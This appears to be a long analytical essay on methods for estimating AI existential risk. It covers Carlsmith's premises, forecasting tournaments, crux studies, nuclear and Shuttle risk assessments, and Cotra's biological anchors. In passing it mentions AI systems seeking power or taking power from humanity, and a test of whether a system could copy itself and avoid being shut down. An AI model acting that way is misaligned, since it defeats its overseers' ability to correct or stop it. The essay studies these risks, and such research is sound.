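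The house example works because Smith has already done the wiring, but one critic pointed out that some of the uncertainty about AI concerns things people can still change. Experts might disagree about alignment because they disagree about a fact of nature or about whether careless developers will have access to the technology. In the second case, a "high-risk world" is partly the result of policy, so it would be a mistake to decide which world we are in and then simply prepare for it.

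### Building one map for everyone

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to model the arguments that Carlsmith discusses in his text but does not include in his six premises. It built on a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah that linked the main disputed claims about AI risk. The team turned arguments into nodes and drew arrows from each claim to the claims it supports. For example, analogies between AI and human evolution became inputs to nodes about how soon powerful AI will arrive and how quickly it will improve. Bates expected the finished model to settle his doubts about whether Carlsmith's structure was right.

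A map with more nodes can include more people's reasons, but everyone who uses it has to accept the same nodes. Carlsmith's reviewers show why that is difficult. Wallace suspects that understanding an AI's goals is closely connected with being able to build it, so he doesn't see the first and third premises as separate questions that can be answered in turn. Soares replaces Carlsmith's definition of dangerous AI with his own, and doesn't think strategic awareness matters much when people use AI to end the danger. Thorstad wants a clearer account of what planning and strategic awareness involve. Two people can also assign 60% to the same node but interpret the node differently.

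A team that adds nodes to satisfy each of these people gets a larger network, in which each person considers some nodes irrelevant and can't give meaningful probabilities for them. Leaving the nodes out means choosing one person's view of the problem. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which grew out of the project and uses the modelling software Analytica, goes back to Carlsmith's six premises. One of Bates's critics proposed keeping several maps with different structures and taking a weighted average of their totals. That would avoid forcing everyone into one structure, but somebody would still have to choose the weights by holistic judgement.

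### How far the list fixes the answer

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AI by 2043 by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps. They gave 60% to inventing the algorithms, 40% to AI learning faster than people do, 16% to running costs falling far enough, 60% to cheap and capable robots, and 46% to producing enough chips and power. The product of these five is about 1%. The other five steps, which reduce it to 0.4%, are avoiding serious disruption from regulation, delays caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression.

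Much of this result follows from their definition of the outcome, which includes physical work. A system that outperformed every scientist and military planner but couldn't control a robot would not meet that definition, yet it could satisfy Carlsmith's first premise. They give a 60% chance that the necessary algorithms will exist by 2043. Their 0.4% should therefore do little to reassure someone who worries about AI taking power.

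Another author reached a p(doom) of 2.76% by listing the ways humanity might avert doom and multiplying the chances that each would fail. His list covers the danger itself, not the arrival of the technology, but here too a longer list tends to give a lower probability. The difference can be large even between two versions of one argument. Someone who has no opinion and answers 50% to every question would get a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% from his three-premise version.

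Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related criticism of the four protections in *AI Survival Stories*, where even odds at each protection gave a 6.25% chance of doom. He argues that, because of how the protections are related, someone with no reason to favour any answer should arrive at a higher figure than one might first think. Indifference is compatible with more than one figure, since it can be applied to outcomes instead of steps. Humanity could be saved by the first, second, third or fourth protection, or not at all, and giving these five outcomes equal chances puts doom at 20%.

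Soares objected that Carlsmith had treated catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome that requires every step in a chain to happen. Lifland made a similar point with board games, in which good players look for positions from which they can expect to win instead of only trying to avoid losing. For AI, such a position might be one in which no company or government is ever likely to release a system that seizes power. Carlsmith's premises prompt readers to ask whether a particular system will cause a disaster, which Lifland thinks makes it easy to forget how many developers have to be careful. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of never making a fatal mistake, the chance that none makes one is only about 60%.

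Carlsmith answered that asking how humanity reaches a good future would bring in other subjects, such as human misuse of AI, disappointing futures without a catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that this would make the project harder, but said one still needs to know which situations are stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

The order of events on a list can matter as well. Another essay on the structure of these models allowed for uncertainty about whether a solution to alignment or a potential catastrophe would come first. This lowered the estimated risk by about a third without any new evidence about AI. An author can also leave out a factor that affects everything else. In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field, published a tree of AI scenarios, and commenters complained that it didn't include takeoff speed (how quickly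 AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it) or the difficulty of alignment. Carlsmith's premises also leave out takeoff speed, which accounted for much of his disagreement with Soares.

People who used Carlsmith's own premises still produced totals from 0.00002% to 65%, so someone with firm opinions can reach almost any conclusion with his map. The layout most influences people who are unsure and give answers near the middle of the scale. Outsiders who know little about AI often answer this way, and surveys like Bates's collect many such answers.

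### Checking the older inputs in 2026

Some of the inputs are already out of date. In 2021, Carlsmith gave the second premise only 80%, mainly because he thought AI systems might not need planning and strategic awareness for most work. By October 2026, AI agents that make plans and carry them out on a computer are ordinary commercial products, so the first two premises look considerably more probable than they did. Aschenbrenner gave the first premise 25%, but by 2024 he was publicly arguing that human-level AI was plausible by 2027.

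Treating both these premises as certain and changing nothing else raises Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 9.9%, close to the figure above 10% that he adopted in 2022. Nanda's rises from 9% to 28%, Tarsney's from 3.5% to 8%, and Garfinkel's from 0.4% to 1.7%. Thorstad's rises sevenfold but stays below one in 500,000. The reviewers remain very far apart because they disagreed most about premises other than those that progress in AI has made more likely to be true.

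In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's map, by contrast, treating the first two steps as certain raises the total probability from 0.4% to only 1.7%, because they expected running costs, robots and chip supply to be the greater obstacles. If running costs also fell far enough, the total would be about 10%. For people citing the paper today, the cost of running AI for an hour of human-level work is a more useful test of its argument than another impressive demonstration.

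Even this simple kind of updating can mislead. The reviewers' probabilities for the later premises applied to systems that might arrive at any time up to 2070. If the systems arrive decades before then, researchers will have less time to work on alignment, and governments will have less time to prepare. Soares said he would be much more optimistic if such systems came only after 2070. An early arrival should therefore raise some of the later probabilities too, so the 9.9% is probably too low for someone who otherwise agrees with Carlsmith's 2021 figures. That person would have to re-estimate the third, fourth and fifth premises for an early arrival, because the old map doesn't contain those numbers.

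## Forecasting tournaments and long-run risk

Carlsmith's reviewers may have to wait until 2070 to learn how accurate their estimates were. In a forecasting tournament, by contrast, people give probabilities for events in the coming weeks or months, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. The largest tournaments have covered world politics, where forecasters seldom have good statistics and have to rely on judgement, as they do with AI. Since 2022, researchers have also asked tournament forecasters about human extinction.

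### Teaching people to forecast

In 2011 IARPA, the research body that later planned the trial of BARD, began a tournament in which five university-based teams forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments on its own forecasters. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to one of two 45-minute courses or to no course. They also randomly assigned forecasters to work alone, alone but able to see others' forecasts, or in a team.

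One course, scenario training, taught people to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees, and avoid giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The other, probability training, taught them to ask how often similar things had happened before, average estimates from several sources, extend trends, and guard against overconfidence.

The table gives average first-year Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question. Mellers and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 2, so the table halves their figures to fit the usual scale from 0 to 1.

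| | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.180 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.195 | 0.190 | 0.170 |
| In a team | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Probability training reduced the error by about a tenth, and working in a team reduced it by about a sixth. Scenario training also helped over the whole time the questions were open, but less than probability training did, and its benefit was clearest in a question's first week. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418.

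Of the two courses, scenario training comes closer to teaching people to draw a probability map. The other course, which was more effective, mostly taught people to find good inputs, especially the frequency of similar events. The courses differed in too many ways to show which lesson mattered, but the result is discouraging for maps of AI catastrophe, because an unprecedented event has no obvious set of similar events to count.

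A good forecasting method can also score badly on a single question. In September 2011 the project asked whether there would be a lethal clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the rate for earlier four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 scored by untrained people working alone. The teams' lower probabilities may still have been more reasonable, and it took many questions to show that training helps.

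After the first year, the project put its 60 best performers, about 2% of the total, in teams of their own and called them superforecasters. Their score for the middle two weeks was 0.095, better than the 0.140 of ordinary teams with probability training. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have moved back towards the average. They also updated their forecasts more often, making nearly eight predictions per question while ordinary teams made fewer than two. Effort and working with other strong forecasters therefore probably explain part of the difference.

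### Rounding numbers to words

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) studied what is lost when words replace numbers, using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. They replaced each number with the midpoint of the range that a verbal category would cover, and the Brier scores got worse. This counts against the objection that a number like 30% is only a guess, and that a vague phrase is more honest about a guess.

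| Categories | Typical increase in error, all forecasters | Typical increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two, as when analysts write only "we assess" | 22% | 142% |
| Three, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 7% | 55% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.2% | 10% |
| Seven of unequal width, the official US scale since 2015 | 0.9% | 1.7% |

These are medians, and the averages are mostly higher. With two categories, the average superforecaster error rose by 562%. Such increases look large partly because superforecasters started with so little error. Someone who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen gets a penalty of 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal categories, raises the penalty to 0.0049, twelve times as much but still tiny.

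Seven well-chosen words would have served most forecasters nearly as well as percentages. The case for numbers is strongest for very skilled forecasters and for very low or very high probabilities. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped especially with very rare events. That is true of superforecasters. When their forecasts were rounded to seven equal categories, their error on those below 15% typically rose by 32%. For the whole group, the same rounding slightly reduced the typical error, so many ordinary forecasters who said 1% would have done better to say 7%. Under a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more severely, the reduction was 7.5%.

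The official American scale uses the same words for every probability up to 5%, and estimates of AI catastrophe often fall in that range. Garfinkel's 0.4% and Tarsney's 3.5% would both be "remote", although one is nearly nine times the other. This loses information only if people can tell such probabilities apart. Superforecasters have shown some ability to do so over short periods. Forecasters in the tournament made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed. Precision helped at every horizon in the data, but no question took many years to resolve.

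Training, teamwork and practice were all associated with a greater ability to make fine distinctions, while education and numeracy made hardly any difference. A dislike of mathematics is therefore a poor reason to avoid numbers. However, Friedman and colleagues asked all their forecasters for numbers and rounded them afterwards. They showed that the numbers contained information that would have been lost in words, but they did not test whether the same people would have judged events any worse if they had reasoned in prose and written down a single figure at the end.

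### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher, applied these methods to human extinction from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some questions would resolve within three years and others not until 2100.

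In the first of the tournament's four stages, participants forecast alone. In the second, they discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. They joined mixed teams in the third stage, and in the fourth each mixed team saw another team's forecasts and reasons. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Since nobody could check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay for it, the organisers also asked participants to predict what the other participants would say.

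Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill was supposed to lead the two groups to agree on good estimates. The median superforecaster ended with a 0.38% probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the median AI expert with 3%, about eight times as high. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates.

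They say this would be puzzling if the participants had used Bayes's rule to weigh faint evidence about the distant future. It makes more sense if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to prove them wrong. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others would be.

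The first finding is weak evidence of bias. Even an unbiased person who thinks the danger will come from systems much more powerful than today's should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is stronger evidence, because the worried participants made a prediction about other people that the organisers could check, and it was wrong.

Participants have suggested practical reasons for the deadlock. Many were tired after months of work by the time the two groups met. They argued in comment threads, though some would have preferred calls, and weeks in separate teams may have made them stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts also weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about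 AI is common in that movement.

A survey of the public that accompanied the tournament suggests that the tournament's estimates may depend partly on how the questions were worded. When the researchers asked for the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of as a percentage, the typical estimate fell by a factor of about a million. The version with odds also gave examples of very rare events, which may account for much of the drop. One of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the whole disagreement between the two groups. Anyone collecting inputs for a map of AI risk could ask for each small probability in both forms and check whether the answers agree.

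### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

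Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
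| QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. By Bayes's rule, each result on its own should therefore multiply the odds favouring the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by that factor. If the four results were independent, the factors would multiply to about 65. They clearly aren't independent, because someone who expects AI to improve slowly will be wrong about all four at once. The combined update should therefore be much closer to the update from a single result.

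Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but their forecasts were more accurate only in AI.

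Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing will change and assuming that the current trend will continue. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or figures that change slowly. The no-change rule also predicts that there will be no catastrophe, and it would be right about that every year until one happened. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat extending the trend. Averaging needs numerical forecasts, as in Mandel and colleagues' work with intelligence analysts, but it doesn't require anyone to break the question into parts.

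The accuracy scores did not show whose estimate of extinction to believe, although people had hoped they would. The correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risk was close to zero for every danger, and none of these correlations was statistically significant. Neither the sceptics nor the worried participants can therefore dismiss the other group as bad forecasters. With so few questions, luck has a large influence on who scores well, which could hide a modest correlation. The near-zero correlations are also consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that skill on ordinary questions carries over to questions about extinction.

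More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have distinctive views on extinction.

### Looking for the source of a disagreement

After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that the sceptics had not spent long enough on the arguments about AI. In the spring of 2023 the institute therefore brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The two groups' medians began at 0.1% and 25%, the figures Lohn cites, and ended at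 0.12% and 20%. Three of the six worried participants who became less worried attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public paid to AI after the release of GPT-4, so some of that small movement came from outside the discussion. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

The researchers recruited these people because they disagreed, so the gap between the two groups doesn't show how far apart experts and forecasters are in general. Their definition of existential catastrophe was also narrow. It included only extinction, or at least a million years with the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. Humanity could lose all power to AI, as in Carlsmith's fifth premise, without this counting as an existential catastrophe.

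The study is relevant to probability maps because it uses *cruxes*, which are questions, usually with an answer due by 2030, that would change someone's estimate of catastrophe. For each crux, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and their probability of catastrophe if it was yes and if it was no. These three numbers make a two-row map under the law of total probability. For example, someone who puts catastrophe at 25% might see a 20% chance of an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and raise her estimate to 29.7% if the event doesn't happen.

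The researchers used such numbers to calculate the *value of information*, which is how much a person should expect the answer to a question to change her estimate. At least half of the participants in each group had a question that was 5 to 10% as informative as learning from an oracle whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The example above falls in that range, which seems high for a question about the next few years.

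The two groups were mostly interested in different questions. The worried participants would learn most from how research on controlling AI systems' goals turned out, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or from seeing AI systems seek power in harmful ways. AI's near-term economic effects, which take up much of the public debate, and many measures of AI's progress mattered little to either group. Both groups cared about whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if testers found this, and the worried participants would worry less if they didn't.

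This question was among the best for bringing the two sides together, but the expected effect for a typical pair of opponents was to narrow their gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The expected reduction is small partly because of arithmetic, so it doesn't by itself show that explicit intermediate questions are nearly useless for settling the argument. Suppose a worried person puts catastrophe at 25%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both see an even chance that testers will find the dangerous ability.

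| Result of the tests | Worried person | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability found | 35% | 1.8% | 33.2 points |
| Ability not found | 15% | 0.2% | 14.8 points |
| Average | 25% | 1% | 24 points |

One of the two results would bring them much closer, yet the average gap is still 24 points. People with consistent credences can't expect to change their minds in a particular direction. So when both give the same probability to each result, and neither result would make the sceptic the more worried of the two, the expected gap can't shrink. It can shrink only when they also disagree about what the tests will find. The 5% therefore shows that the two sides had few such disagreements about the years up to 2030, but it doesn't measure how much they would learn.

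The questions did more to locate the disagreement than to reduce it. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, with sceptics giving a 90% chance and worried participants 88%. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups' estimates of the risk this century differ by a factor of more than 150, but they are close to agreement about the next thousand years. Over that period, sceptics put the chance of extinction or some other severe harm from AI, such as the death of half the population, at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

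Although an essay could have made each of these points, finding them took separate questions with numerical answers, because both sides would accept the statements "AI will probably become very powerful" and "this could end badly."

The researchers also didn't ask how the cruxes depend on each other, although if testers find power-seeking AI, AI can probably also do more work by itself. Nobody can therefore work out the combined effect of several answers in 2030 on the gap. The institute's work on conditional trees, which join such questions into a larger structure, is one attempt to go further.

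The groups also differed in ways that no list of questions covered. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived on their continents. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one commenter suggested that this might have little to do with taste, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it will happen, while a sceptic can point to history. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for them, and that it is a bad sign if an argument fails to persuade people with a record of good predictions. The Olympiad result weakens that reply a little, because superforecasters' record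 on AI was worse than their general record.

A third commenter noticed that the worried group began its own summary with the claim that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics left this claim out of their summary of the worried group's position. So the worried group was treating survival as the outcome that requires a chain of steps, as Soares wanted Carlsmith to do, and the sceptics had not recognised this as a central point.

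### The comparison that nobody has run

All these tournaments tested people who gave numbers. None of the organisers randomly assigned some people to write out scenarios with probabilities and others to argue in prose before giving a holistic estimate. In the 2022 tournament everyone did some of both, since participants wrote explanations as well as forecasts. If the worried experts turn out to have been right, the reason may be their trust in arguments with several steps, but it may also be their knowledge of AI or the people they spent time with.

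The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned well over a thousand volunteers to different methods and kept nearly all of them for most of a year, so a test comparing probability maps with informal argument on short-run questions is practical. The test would not settle which method is better for the questions about 2100, because those remain unresolved.

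## How explicit risk models fared once outcomes were known

Engineers have drawn probability maps of rare disasters since the 1970s, and some of those disasters have since happened. Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle now have records long enough to compare with the estimates. Forecasts of AI progress from 2020 and 2021 are also old enough to check in part, although the event they lead up to hasn't happened.

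### How the Reactor Safety Study built its estimate

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how likely a major reactor accident was. No large commercial plant had had one, so the probability could not be estimated from past accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, proposed calculating the risk from the failure rates of a reactor's parts. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Stephen Hanauer, a Commission adviser who was worried about the idea: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

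Rasmussen's team produced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. It was the first *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) of nuclear power, which means it calculated the chance of a system failure from the chances of component failures. The team had no records of core meltdowns, but it had records of failed pumps, valves and switches.

The study combined event trees with fault trees. Each event tree started with a mishap such as a burst pipe, and the fault trees gave the probability that each safety system would then fail.

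In an invented example, a reactor's emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if a single valve sticks. Each pump fails 1 time in 100, and the valve sticks 1 time in 1,000. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000, so the fault tree gives about a 1.1 in 1,000 chance that cooling fails. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), the event tree gives a core melt by this route about once in 900,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's team did this kind of calculation for a great many routes at two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

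Adding up the probabilities of the routes to a core melt gave a total of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors could expect one core melt about every 200 years. The executive summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

### The Lewis committee's verdict

In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group published its findings in September 1978 as *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues). It approved of event trees and fault trees and wanted regulators to use them more. It could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the error bounds were much too narrow, because data were often thin, some of the statistics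 were questionable, and nobody knew how to quantify failures with a common cause.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had already shown that a common cause can disable many safety systems at once. A worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the material around some electrical cables. In the invented fault tree, a fire that knocked out both pumps 1 time in 1,000 would be ten times as likely as two separate pump failures.

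The study was also hard to check. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission summary of the review, critics had great trouble following a line of thought through the study, and the staff had ignored or evaded some sound objections. This weakens the claim that maps make reasoning easier to criticise. A six-line table does make it easier, but a map with thousands of entries can be harder to follow than an essay.

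Lewis agreed on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the findings might be right but that no one could measure whether they were. Early in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and stopped treating the study's figure for the overall risk of reactor accidents as reliable.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* disagreed that the direction of the study's error was unknowable. It compared Lewis's review with two others published by the electricity industry's research institute, and concluded that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12 and couldn't have understated it by as much as a factor of 4. But it also judged the study's error bars too small by a factor of 13.

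### Three Mile Island and after

On 28 March 1979, a few weeks after the Commission's statement, a pump failure at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cut off the normal supply of cooling water to the steam generators. A relief valve then opened and stuck open. The operators misread their instruments and thought there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, but very little radiation escaped.

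The study had anticipated much of this. It found that small leaks, interruptions to normal running and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. Lewis and his colleagues had complained before the accident that research and regulation didn't reflect this finding. The study also found that most melted cores would do little harm outside the plant.

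The overall probability did less well. American commercial reactors had run for only 400 or 500 reactor-years before the accident at Three Mile Island, so at the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melted core by then was about 2%. One accident can't refute that estimate, just as one nomination couldn't refute Silver's 2% for Trump. But the accident exposed a weakness in the model, which dealt mainly with operators who failed to do something, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island turned down equipment that was working.

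By 2011, the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five cores had melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one core melt per 2,900 reactor-years, or one accident per 4,800 if Fukushima counts once because a single tsunami caused all three melts. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.7, and the chance of three or more about 4%. If the true rate had been 12 times lower, as Science Applications thought most likely, the chance of three or more would have been about 1 in 30,000.

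The comparison isn't entirely fair to Rasmussen, whose team studied two American plants. Chernobyl had a very different design, and neither of the American plants faced a tsunami like Fukushima's. The American record is more relevant but provides less evidence. Since Three Mile Island, American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another melted core. The chance of that is about 82% if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and about 45% if it is 1 in 5,000, so the record barely distinguishes between the two rates.

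After 1979, plant operators also got better training and clearer instruments, so the record tests the 1975 estimate on safer plants than it described. The models changed too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission released a draft of a later study of severe accidents in 1987, substantially rewrote both the analysis and the report after outside criticism, and put the second version through two more peer reviews. Rasmussen noted that the study's core-melt figures were close to his. But two models that share a method can share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with events.

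The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry's safety record, argues that such mistakes persist. It says plant risk assessments assume fewer worker errors and less ageing than experience shows. It also says they omit a route to harm, because they consider only damage to the core and not the danger from spent fuel stored in pools.

### The Space Shuttle

The best-known figure for the Shuttle's risk, management's 1 in 100,000, did not come from a risk model. Feynman investigated it after *Challenger* broke up in 1986, and pointed out in his appendix to the presidential commission's report that it implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

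A safety officer had found that 121 of almost 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might get the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that a crewed vehicle had to be much more reliable.

In a memoir, Feynman describes asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would fail. The engineers put it at around 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager's answer sounded cautious. He wrote that he couldn't quantify it, and that NASA judged reliability from past experience, quality control and engineering judgement. But when Feynman pressed him, he gave 1 in 100,000.

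The engineers' figures, including the estimates near 1 in 100 for the whole vehicle, were judgements too. NASA had little interest in formal risk models at the time. In the 1960s, General Electric had calculated a less than 5% chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home. NASA stopped using such numbers and then succeeded in six of its seven attempts. General Electric's model was wrong by far more than the Reactor Safety Study.

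NASA returned to probabilistic risk assessment after *Challenger*. The Shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011, and two ended in the loss of the orbiter, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. The table's last column gives the chance of at least two losses if the estimate had been right for every flight.

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Where it came from | Chance of two or more losses |
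|---|---|---|---|
| NASA management, before 1986 | 1 in 100,000 | Judgement | About 1 in a million |
| Working engineers, before 1986 | About 1 in 100 | Judgement | 39% |
| Risk assessment of 1995 | About 1 in 140 | Model | 25% |
| Risk assessment near the end | About 1 in 90 | Model | 44% |

The record counts overwhelmingly against the managers. Exactly two losses in 135 flights is about 260,000 times as probable if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 as it is if the risk is 1 in 100,000. The record can't show whether the engineers or the models were more accurate, because the outcome is unsurprising under all three of the other estimates. The informal judgement of the engineers who worked on the hardware was about as good as the later models, but their managers' judgement, also informal, was badly wrong.

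NASA also applied its final model to the Shuttle as it had been in the early 1980s, before the changes that followed the two accidents. The estimated risk of losing the Shuttle was about 1 in 10 per flight, higher than even the engineers had estimated. At that rate, the Shuttle had an 8% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* without a loss. NASA may have been lucky, or the retrospective figure may be too high. The result can't count as a successful forecast, because NASA's analysts knew how both Shuttles had been lost.

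Explicit calculation could mislead people at NASA as well. On several flights before *Challenger*, hot gas eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, and engineers used a formula to predict how far the erosion would go. Feynman objected that they had obtained part of the formula by fitting a curve to data on a similar material, and that its uncertainties were large. When erosion reached a third of the way through a ring, officials spoke of a safety factor of three, even though the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all.

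### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a model of when people would be able to afford to train *transformative AI*, which she defined as AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. She first estimated how much computation the training would take, using several guesses based on nature, called *biological anchors*, such as the computation done by a human brain. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, she divided 90% of her probability among these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

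She then estimated how fast the available computation would grow as companies spent more, chips got cheaper, and better algorithms got more out of each calculation. Multiplying these three factors gives the growth in "effective" computation, and the forecast date is when the supply reaches the requirement. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

Cotra's forecast can't be scored yet, and the 2050s could still be right if the standard is an economic transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. But several of her inputs can now be checked against data. In 2025, John Crox used Epoch AI's measurements to check them and the inputs to Tom Davidson's later version of the model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes his results. Scott Alexander, who wrote it, is generous to Cotra, although he also helped write AI 2027, a rival forecast.

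Both models came close on companies' willingness to spend and on the price of computation, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But they badly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year when it improved by about 200%. Mostly for that reason, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. If growth is constant, a trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one.

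Cotra's main source for the 30% was a paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She expected slower progress on transformative AI because researchers couldn't work on it directly, so she lowered the figure. Her adjustment made the error worse, but 68% would also have been much too low. Progress at the frontier was much faster than progress on an easier task where people had already found the obvious improvements.

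She had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. A pseudonymous critic, Nostalgebraist, argued early on that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two parameters, and mentioned the algorithm forecast in passing. Most other critics objected to the stranger anchors, such as the computation done by every brain in evolutionary history, but removing every anchor except a human brain planning over hours or days barely changes the answer.

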